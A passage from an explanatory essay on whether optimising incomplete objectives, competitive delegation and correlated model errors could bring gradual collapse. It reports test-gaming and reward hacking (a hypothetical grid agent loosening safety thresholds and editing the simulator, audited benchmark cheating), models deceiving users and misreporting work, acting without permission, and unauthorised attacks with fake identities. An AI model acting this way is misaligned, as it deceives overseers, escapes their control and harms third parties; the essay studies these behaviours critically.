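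In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Every inexact measure has this problem. It is fairly mild, because the chosen players are still better than average, though by less than their height suggests.

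The extremal variant occurs when optimisation pushes the world outside the range in which anyone checked the measure. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its highest readings no longer match the damage the wind does.

In the causal variant, someone raises the measure without advancing the goal. For example, a teacher can raise scores by altering grades, but the students learn nothing from it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version in AI training. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model that predicts human ratings may learn to favour length, and a system trained to maximise those predicted ratings will write longer answers that are no better. According to the same paper, its models were too weak for the remaining variant, but later ones would probably be capable of it.

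In the remaining variant, which is adversarial, another agent with its own goals responds to the measure. In a well-known story from colonial India, which may not be true, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In AI training, the agent that exploits the measure can be the system being trained.

### A small worked example

Suppose a town has ten units of resources to divide between new houses (x) and flood defences (y), so x + y = 10. The true value to residents is √x + √y, so more of either is better, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The town's AI system uses a proxy that counts only x. The last column shows the same choices with a different true value, ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm.

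| x | y | Proxy | √x + √y | ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | 3.26 | −2.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 | falls without limit as y nears 0 |

If the town starts at (1, 9), moving to (5, 5) raises both the proxy and the true value. Moving on to (10, 0) raises the proxy from 5 to 10 but cuts the true value from 4.47 to 3.16. Because the proxy rises steadily throughout, nobody watching it alone could tell when the harm began.

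With square roots, the harm is limited, because a town with no flood defences still gets 3.16 from its houses. With logarithms, the loss has no limit. Each halving of y subtracts about 0.69, however little is left. Removing the last hundredth of a unit adds only 0.01 to the proxy, but no number of houses could make up for the loss. Square roots suit omitted goods that people would miss. An argument about collapse depends on omitted goods that people can't live without, such as drinking water, and logarithms suit those.

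### When the loss is unlimited

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result. People in the model care about L attributes of the world, and their true utility U is continuous and rises with each attribute. A constraint C, also continuous and rising in each attribute, limits which states are possible. Each attribute k has a minimum value, b_k. The system receives a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each of those, and it maximises the proxy within the constraint.

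Their first theorem shows that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the system could lower one of these attributes slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

This need not be a disaster, since the lowest value might be tolerable. The second theorem gives the exact condition under which the loss can be as large as one likes:

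The set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact for every u

if and only if

for every u, every such proxy and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that, if b_k < B, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or lower.

A compact set is closed and bounded. In practice, the condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The guarantee also requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The logarithmic town meets this requirement if each good is measured by its logarithm, which can fall without limit. In the square-root town, the loss stops early because y cannot fall below 0.

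Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their proxy includes only the first two. As the system optimises this proxy, the designers' utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens in the simulation whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

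### Remedies within the model

One remedy is to forbid the system from changing anything its proxy leaves out, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. If the town starts at (2, 2) with six units unspent, a system that must leave y alone can move to (8, 2), which raises true value from 2.83 to 4.24. But it is hard to get a system to leave alone the many things that nobody has listed.

People can also revise the proxy as they go. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a system could destroy a huge amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in its score, and the only safe response would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, one that never wastes resources. People then update the proxy to include the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. At (1, 9), an extra unit of x is worth about 0.5 and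 an extra unit of y about 0.17, so the proxy should include x. By (5, 5) the two are worth the same, and the system should stop. Revising the proxy works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not interfere with their revisions.

Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state, provided that utility and the constraint have well-behaved curves and that people know how much each attribute matters at every step.

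In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth finds this requirement hard to accept, since people use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters. He more modestly suggests that we stop optimising when things start getting worse. Even that requires noticing the decline and knowing that the system caused it, which is difficult when the effects are delayed or a natural disaster happens at the same time.

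### Is the theorem about the right thing?

Neth also argues that compactness is too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it implies only that harm would follow if some omitted attribute could fall far enough. In the square-root town, an unrestricted system that starts from (2, 2) ends at (10, 0), and true value rises from 2.83 to 3.16. Residents are better off than at the start, even though flood defences have fallen to zero.

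It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Many people think there is a limit to how bad things can get, and a proxy can clearly still do harm if they are right. Neth instead proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. The square-root town meets this condition from (5, 5), since no state without flood defences is worth more than 3.16, but it does not meet it from (2, 2).

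This condition is better for assessing the collapse scenario because we can check it against particular goods. For example, nobody would trade the present world for one with the minimum possible drinking water, however many houses it had. But Neth's argument, like the original theorem, describes only where optimisation ends up, not how long it takes to get there. It also assumes that the optimiser controls everything that changes, whereas an insurer's system that stops selling policies on one coast controls far less.

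The measure can also contain random error, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study mathematically in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They find that whether pushing the measure further is useless or harmful depends on how common very large errors are. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) add a case from related work in which optimisation keeps helping because large errors are rare compared with large differences in the goal.

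Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI because its errors can grow in many directions that nobody has measured, so they want to limit optimisation. Their premise justifies caution, but it does not establish that the errors have the dangerous pattern, since unmeasured errors could also fit the benign case.

### Objectives that judge only results

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that even a very rich objective, far more detailed than a count of houses, would not prevent the problem in these models if the system were sufficiently capable. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only the outcome, not how the system achieved it. The alternative is to score the system's actions, as developers do when they train a system to imitate people. Scoring outcomes is attractive because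 a developer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

A hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid illustrates the danger. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would be much safer, because engineers would reject its changes before they reached the grid.

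The formal argument compares two baselines. The first is a system that acts without knowing anything about its environment or what its designer wants, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. It is useless but does little harm, so the resulting world is about as good as today's. The second is a highly capable system that pursues an arbitrary objective and rearranges the world to suit it. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be far worse. They define a catastrophe as any result whose value is below a threshold between the two baselines, which includes bad results well short of collapse.

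To stay above the threshold, an objective must contain a minimum amount of information about what the designer wants:

bits ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is the highest average probability, over all outcomes, with which a capable system could bring about one particular outcome. D is a statistical distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the threshold and the results of optimising an arbitrary objective, and it grows as acceptable outcomes get rarer. Roughly, the designer has to identify one acceptable outcome, then another in case the first is impossible, and so on about 1/p times. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that identifying one outcome would take terabytes of information and that the designer would have to identify millions or billions of outcomes, which is more information than any developer could supply.

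Capability matters because the proof assumes a system that has an accurate model of its environment and maximises its score. A weaker system would never find the extreme outcomes in which a high score no longer matches what the designer wants.

The bound depends heavily on the inputs. In the simplest version of the model, every outcome is either acceptable or not. Suppose one in a thousand is acceptable, the designer wants an acceptable result at least half the time, and p is one in a billion. The bound is then about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, and developers train language models on far more text than that. The bound is prohibitive only if acceptable outcomes are vastly rarer. They may well be, if the count includes every possible stream of future data, since most of those streams would be noise.

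A bigger weakness is the assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. In practice, an engineer who says "no blackouts" rules out an enormous number of outcomes in two words. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value, and argue that the amount of information required could remain just as prohibitive. But they still assume the groups are independent of one another, and leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

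They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose a system optimises for a higher score but is penalised for straying from the harmless default behaviour. However little information the objective can contain, some choice of objective and optimisation strength makes the system do better than the default, provided only that some harmless behaviours are better than others. In the square-root town, the right amount of optimisation takes residents from (1, 9) to (5, 5) and no further. Developers already do something similar when they stop training early or keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. The proof shows that a safe and useful setting exists, but not how to find it or how large the benefit would be.

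### Models that have read what people want

Unlike the optimisers in these proofs, today's language models learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing before anyone gives them a task, and that writing contains a lot of information about what people value. A model asked to reduce outages can work out that engineers want the power on and the equipment intact, so it need not treat the outage count as its whole purpose.

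Marklund and colleagues concede that developers usually stop training a model before they release it, and that a model that no longer learns is not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective, though it might behave as if it were. Maier and colleagues point out that developers train general-purpose models in several stages with partly conflicting objectives, and that no trained model satisfies its training objective exactly. This makes a model less likely to pursue only one bad measure, but also makes it harder to know what the model does pursue.

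Many developers follow training on human text with reinforcement learning, which weakens the objection. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, such as passing a set of software tests. This can lead to reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the intended task. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gives models tasks to complete with software tools, found exploits in 13.9% of cases for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, compares this with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without the same reinforcement learning. One pair of models isn't conclusive, but the comparison suggests that a model can know from human writing what people want and still learn to maximise its score.

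### How often models cheat on tests

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026), an audit at the evaluation company Scale AI, examined 3,810 attempts that had already passed one of five benchmarks. A program searched each record for suspicious steps, one AI judge classified the attempt, and another challenged the verdict. An attempt counted as a violation only if there was evidence of a specific trick, a deliberate choice to use it (unless the trick was deceptive in itself), and a connection between the trick and the grade.

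The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests models on repairing real software. In some of its tasks, the official repair was still in the project's version history, where a model could copy it.

| Developer | Earlier model | Next model compared | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

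These percentages are shares of passed tasks, not of all attempts, and a task counts if any passing attempt was a violation. The rise fits the first premise well, because more capable models found tricks that earlier ones had missed. Among the tasks that both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed, GPT-5.6 Sol alone cheated on 70 and GPT-5.1 alone cheated on one.

The later fall in cheating counts against any claim that capability by itself makes cheating worse. Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks, which could have made its rate look lower, but Fable 5 had still cheated on 67% of the tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to better alignment, because access to the version history and the internet differed between the groups of tests. The cause could be better training or restricted access. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every model tested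 looked for leaked answers on hard coding tasks even when no answers could leak, and considers this a learned shortcut.

Results also vary widely between tests. Claude Opus 4.5 had an exploit rate of 0% on the Reward Hacking Benchmark, but *SpecBench* (2026) reports 84% for the same model on Kernel-Bench, a set of tasks about writing fast code for graphics chips. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate of the three models tested on Kernel-Bench, at 70.5%. METR, an independent evaluator, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. Luo and colleagues say one possible reason is that the model could see the scoring code in the first set. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling such rates because they depend on what a model can see and what the evaluators count as cheating.

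*SpecBench* gives more direct evidence about optimisation because it also varied how long the systems could work. The gap between the measured score and real performance grew when the systems had more steps. This is the pattern expected from the worked example, although these systems were exploiting flaws in a test rather than using up flood defences.

Developers run their own tests for cheating, often using tasks that have no honest solution, so any apparent success reveals a trick. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for the earlier Opus 4.6. An instruction not to cheat reduced these rates to 20% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks in a computer's graphical interface, Mythos Preview cheated 13.3% of the time without the instruction and 3.8% with it, but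 Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24%). Rates on impossible tasks probably overstate how often a model cheats in ordinary work, where an honest answer usually exists, but they show that telling a model what one wants is an unreliable fix.

The measurements also have weaknesses. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) calls current methods underdeveloped, partly because many rely on AI judges to read a model's reasoning afterwards. Luo and colleagues checked their judges against two human reviewers on 39 attempts. The humans agreed with each other on 31, and the judges matched them on all 31. This result is reassuring, but the sample is small, and the eight attempts on which the humans disagreed were presumably the hardest to judge.

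### Harmless and fixable cases

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking did little harm and that developers could usually fix them. In a typical example, which Maier and colleagues retell, an AI playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect points and never finished the race.

Luo and colleagues' audit shows that some flawed tasks are easy to repair, while others need more than one fix. In one task, they removed the official repair from the version history, and fresh attempts then passed honestly. In another, an early patch blocked the recorded trick but left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. They removed that copy too, and no later attempt reached the protected material. In a third task, models had downloaded a description of a robot that they were supposed to reconstruct. With the internet blocked,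 Fable 5 succeeded honestly once in three attempts and the other models failed every time, which showed that the original passes had greatly exaggerated what the models could do.

These examples suggest that an incomplete objective doesn't always lead to disaster, but they come from unusually favourable conditions. A benchmark has a known correct answer, the auditors have a full record of what the system did, and a failed repair only means running the benchmark again. An energy company can also patch its agent's objective, but it may learn which threshold mattered only after the blackout.

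## Why flawed systems would be widely used and kept in use

An energy company could avoid this danger by not letting an agent maintain its software. The second premise is that most organisations won't make that choice, and will instead use systems with incomplete objectives widely and keep using them after the flaws start to show. The usual explanation is competition, which could push organisations to adopt AI, influence which systems they copy from one another, and change how a system behaves during training.

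### The pressure to delegate

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how a company might gradually hand over control to AI. At first, people carefully check everything the AI produces. After months without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. If the AI has written successful advertisements from detailed instructions for a year, managers may just ask it for a new campaign. To let it carry out such open-ended tasks, the company may give it access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems, and the power to hire and fire. A company that refuses to hand over control is slower and more expensive than its rivals, so it loses business to them.

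Each of these steps is reasonable given what the managers know. A year of good advertisements is evidence that the system can write advertisements, but much weaker evidence about rare failures or about effects on people whose losses never appear in the company's reports.

Some invented numbers for the insurer in the coastal region show why harm to others need not slow adoption. Suppose it handles 100,000 applications a year, and each costs $50 to review with staff and $10 with AI. Delegating saves $4 million. Suppose the AI's decisions also cost the town $6 million a year in lost ability to rebuild. The insurer and the town are together $2 million worse off, but the insurer gains whenever

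S > q × H

where S is the saving, H is the harm to others, and q is the fraction of that harm the insurer expects to pay for through damages, fines or lost customers. Here it would have to expect to pay for more than two thirds of the harm before keeping its staff made financial sense.

An owner who cares about the town could keep the staff. But if a rival delegates the work to AI and uses the savings to lower premiums, this owner has to match the price out of profits or lose customers. The owner can then keep the staff only as long as the profits last. The early steps of Critch's production web follow the same reasoning.

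Governments face different pressures from companies because a ministry can't go bankrupt. Armed forces may delegate decisions to AI because an enemy that decides faster could win a battle, while a tax office is more likely to do so because its budget is tight. Citizens can't switch to another tax office if its system treats them badly, so a flawed system may stay in use there even without much competition.

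### How far delegation has gone

Hendrycks wrote in 2023 that many companies already used AI for jobs ranging from advertising to trading securities. The Singapore Consensus reports that deployment of AI agents rose sharply in 2025 and continued to rise into 2026.

The competitive argument also assumes that delegating work to AI makes a company faster or lowers its costs. If it does neither, the company gains no advantage for its rivals to match. Widespread use alone therefore doesn't show that competition is forcing companies to delegate.

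Delegation has gone much further in software and AI research. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. These companies compete fiercely, which fits the argument, but they also have the best models and the people who know the most about using them.

AI still does not run most of a society's essential functions. Human judges decide court cases, central bankers set interest rates, and engineers are responsible for the power grid, though all of them may use advisory software.

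If Hendrycks is right, people could gradually hand these jobs to AI, supervising it less as its record of success grows. Whether that is dangerous depends on what the AI is doing and whether the checks would find the failures that matter.

### Selection among systems

Hendrycks's main argument is about which AI systems spread. He applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three without genes or reproduction, because companies adapt them to different jobs, developers build new versions from old ones, and others copy successful designs.

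A system's fitness here means how widely it spreads, which may differ from how much good it does. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI not to break the law and a less responsible company telling its AI not to get caught breaking the law. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes perform better. He also compares an AI that is easy to switch off with one that has become part of a company's daily operations. If both cause trouble, the company is more likely to keep the one that would be disruptive to remove, even if neither AI wants to survive.

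Hendrycks refers to the Price equation, a general description of how a trait changes in a population. It can be written as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is how much each system spreads, Δz is the change in the trait from one version to the next, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures selection. The second measures changes made along the way, for example by a developer who retrains a system.

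Suppose 10% of systems are lax about obeying the law, the rest are strict, and lax systems spread 10% faster in each round of replacement. If nobody retrains the systems, the lax share rises to 10.9% after one round and reaches half after about 23 rounds. That takes about 23 years if companies replace their systems annually, but less than four years if they replace them every two months. If developers retrain one in ten lax systems to be strict in each round, the lax share instead falls to 9.8% after the first round and keeps falling.

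Therefore, under the equation, whether bad systems win depends on how large the advantage of being lax is and how hard people work to remove it. Hendrycks expects competition to weaken that effort, but accepts that enough global coordination could prevent the struggle that drives selection.

Hendrycks's historical evidence is that developers have repeatedly given up safety properties for performance. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and people found its decisions harder to follow. Language models then acquired abilities their developers had not expected. This history supports the claim that developers will accept less transparency in return for better results. Hendrycks also concludes that the most successful AI agents will be selfish, meaning that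 they behave in ways that spread them at others' expense. The history supports this stronger conclusion less well, because a system that nobody can inspect may still do what its users want.

The collapse argument doesn't depend on the stronger conclusion. A lending system with an incomplete objective can spread simply because it is cheap, as long as what the objective omits doesn't make lenders less likely to use it.

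### Training to win customers and votes

Competition can also affect a system's behaviour directly, if a company trains it on the outputs that win. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, a model read a description of a real electronic product and wrote two pitches for it. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different biographies, who commented on the pitches and chose between them. The model then trained on the pitch that most of them preferred. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the customers' comments.

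The elections task used candidates' biographies and simulated voters, and the social media task used news articles and simulated readers. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. The models had instructions to stay truthful. A different model, GPT-4o, then compared each message with its source and looked for harmful content.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The third column shows how often the trained model beat its untrained version, so 50% would mean no improvement.

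| Task | Model | Contests won | False or misleading content measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation of the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation of the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
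| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the elections task also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% of Qwen's messages and from 23.0% to 25.0% of Llama's. In one sales example, the untrained model advertised a watch case without mentioning its material. After training with text feedback, its ad praised the case's soft silicone, although silicone was not in the product description.

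El and Zou summarise their results mostly as relative increases, which look larger than the absolute changes. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. Their abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4% in votes.

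Llama is an important exception on social media, where it won more readers while spreading less disinformation. The results also changed when El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education, income and where they lived instead of by biography. The trained models still won more contests, and on average populism rose by 19% and misrepresentation by 18%, but disinformation in the elections task did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Competition for an audience seems to encourage some kinds of deception more reliably than others.

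Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 paired comparisons (56.2%). However, they only compared descriptions and did not have to use the products. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which might reduce the effect.

The experiment therefore gives moderate support to the idea of training pressure. It shows that optimising for an audience can make a model less honest even when nobody asks for dishonesty, but the absolute increases in dishonesty were mostly small and the models were weak by today's standards. A seller with such a model would have little reason to retrain it unless customers found out or a regulator intervened. OpenAI's service rejected the election task when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on it, but they found no comparable restriction on sales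 or social media.

### What makes companies hold back

Customers can be a strong check on bad products. One of Hendrycks's examples is Internet Explorer, which Microsoft once used its monopoly to promote. As websites became more advanced, users often ran into broken pages, and the browser got a reputation for being slow, unstable and insecure. Microsoft's position protected it for a while, but people moved to other browsers, and Microsoft released the final version in 2022.

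Liability and regulation raise q, the fraction of the harm that a company expects to pay for. American consumer law prohibits deceptive sales practices, so a seller could face legal trouble over the invented silicone. The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act add safety requirements for developers of the most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet such requirements and says that its internal practices sometimes go beyond the law.

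Political pressure can have an effect before a new law passes. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was slowing its AI development after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations. TechSpot notes that the announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that refused to slow down.

The competitive pressure was still visible. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI's rival Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were strong enough to continue without slowing down. Both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI had already paused some work on its Astra model that month because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this possibly the first public example of a leading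 developer slowing work on a model over such concerns.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI went further and scrapped the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two areas of OpenAI's alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

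On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra 6.1 because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI with taking its duty to limit harm seriously, but treats the threatened loss of users as evidence that developers have a clear financial incentive to offer the best model on the market.

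The case is good evidence against a strong version of the second premise, that competition always forces companies to release whatever they have. OpenAI had a more capable model almost ready but abandoned the release because of problems it found in its own tests. These problems were similar to those in the collapse scenario, since the model kept pursuing its task at the expense of things its users cared about.

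The decision is weaker evidence that developers will keep holding back. Zeff calls it a rare case. OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions while it worked on the problems, and in November it released a successor, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its new frontier model for the hardest projects. The delay therefore lasted about seven weeks. If OpenAI fixed the problems in that time, the delay served its purpose. But the case doesn't show whether a company would permanently give up a profitable product, which would cost much more than a short delay.

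The earlier GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market. Jackson describes simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute in which this model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it described as real. A company may find it easier to hold back a product that customers don't have yet than to withdraw one they already depend on.

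Jackson mainly objects to a private company making this decision alone. Competitors might take advantage of a delay, and companies that are behind have a strong incentive to ignore safety concerns to catch up. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework said the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" (Fortune, 2025). In 2026, OpenAI promised to work with other developers on shared standards and to advocate international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. Such rules would weaken the pressure to ignore safety concerns because a company would no longer have to slow down alone.

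### Which harms the brakes catch

These checks work best when harm is visible, quick and easy to trace. A hacked company knows it has a problem and can often find out who caused it. A customer whose browser keeps crashing can install another the same day. But even obvious harm may take time to become known. Jackson reports that OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data, and that the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks.

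Harm is easier to miss when it accumulates from many small effects. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework defines systemic risk as a foreseeable possibility of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. A model that helped cause a major blackout could meet this definition, but a thousand lending systems that gradually cut off credit to poor towns probably would not. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so this threshold does not govern everything the company does.

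The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra would also miss the problem in the coastal region, because they measured whether a model was honest with its user and stayed within its instructions. The insurer's system could pass both tests by reporting every cancelled policy accurately and asking permission before each change. The homeowners who lost their cover are no longer customers, so they can't punish the insurer by leaving. If they sued, they would struggle to show how much of the town's decline the insurer caused and how much the bank or the building supplier did. With q close to zero, the insurer keeps nearly all of the $4 million it saves each year.

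## How the errors of many systems combine

The insurer in the coastal region would do little lasting harm if other insurers made different mistakes, since one company's excessive caution would offset another's recklessness. According to the third premise, the errors of many systems don't offset each other enough, because they add up or amplify one another.

### The case for safety in numbers

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter is right more than half the time and votes independently, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows. Three voters who are each right 70% of the time will have a correct majority 78% of the time. With 101 such voters, the figure is above 99.9%.

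Suppose a thousand lenders' systems each estimate the share of borrowers on a stretch of coast who will default, and are typically off by one percentage point. If their errors are independent, the estimates that are too high will largely offset those that are too low, and the average will typically be off by only about 0.03 points. Markets also give lenders a reason to correct mistakes, since a lender that recognises good borrowers whom others refuse can profit from them.

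Anyone who defends the third premise has to explain why this would fail. The systems might share their errors, the harm they do might fall on others, they might measure one another instead of the world, or one failure might cause the next.

### Shared errors

Suppose n systems have errors with the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. This is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The sum of the errors has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

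σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The part divided by n shrinks as more systems join, but the first ρ stays. The table shows the typical error (standard deviation) of the average when each system's typical error is 1.

| Number of systems | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand systems do hardly better than ten. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses an equivalent formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), to calculate how many independent systems would be as informative as n systems with correlation ρ. For a thousand systems at a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 3.3.

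A bias that all the systems share does not average out. If every system underestimates flood losses by two points, their average estimate is two points too low, however many systems there are.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, their answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. More accurate models therefore will not necessarily make more varied errors.

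Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of this agreement may arise because good models prefer wrong answers that are closer to the truth. Shared mistakes are still a problem when people rely on several models to check one another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, even though at least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of them. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

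Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual records would have been about 94% accurate, but the panel's was 72% accurate. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns about this kind of unanimous error, because an operator who sees several systems agree will usually take it as confirmation.

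People share errors too. Groups of human annotators in the same data were equivalent to four to six independent votes. The comparison with language models favors the humans somewhat, because human opinion also defined the correct answer, but it suggests that replacing people with models could reduce variety.

Forecasting resembles the work of lenders and insurers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that smaller models also share errors. Thirty rough numerical estimates from different models were about as informative as 1.65 independent ones, and averaging across models left their bias almost unchanged in three of four comparisons.

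Average correlations can also hide how often all systems fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). This is about 2.5 times the rate that a standard statistical model predicts from the correlations between pairs, although with so few cases the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4. This matters for collapse because a society can absorb errors shared by some systems much more easily than errors shared by nearly all of them.

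### How much variety helps

An optimist can reply that better models may share more of their errors but also make fewer of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

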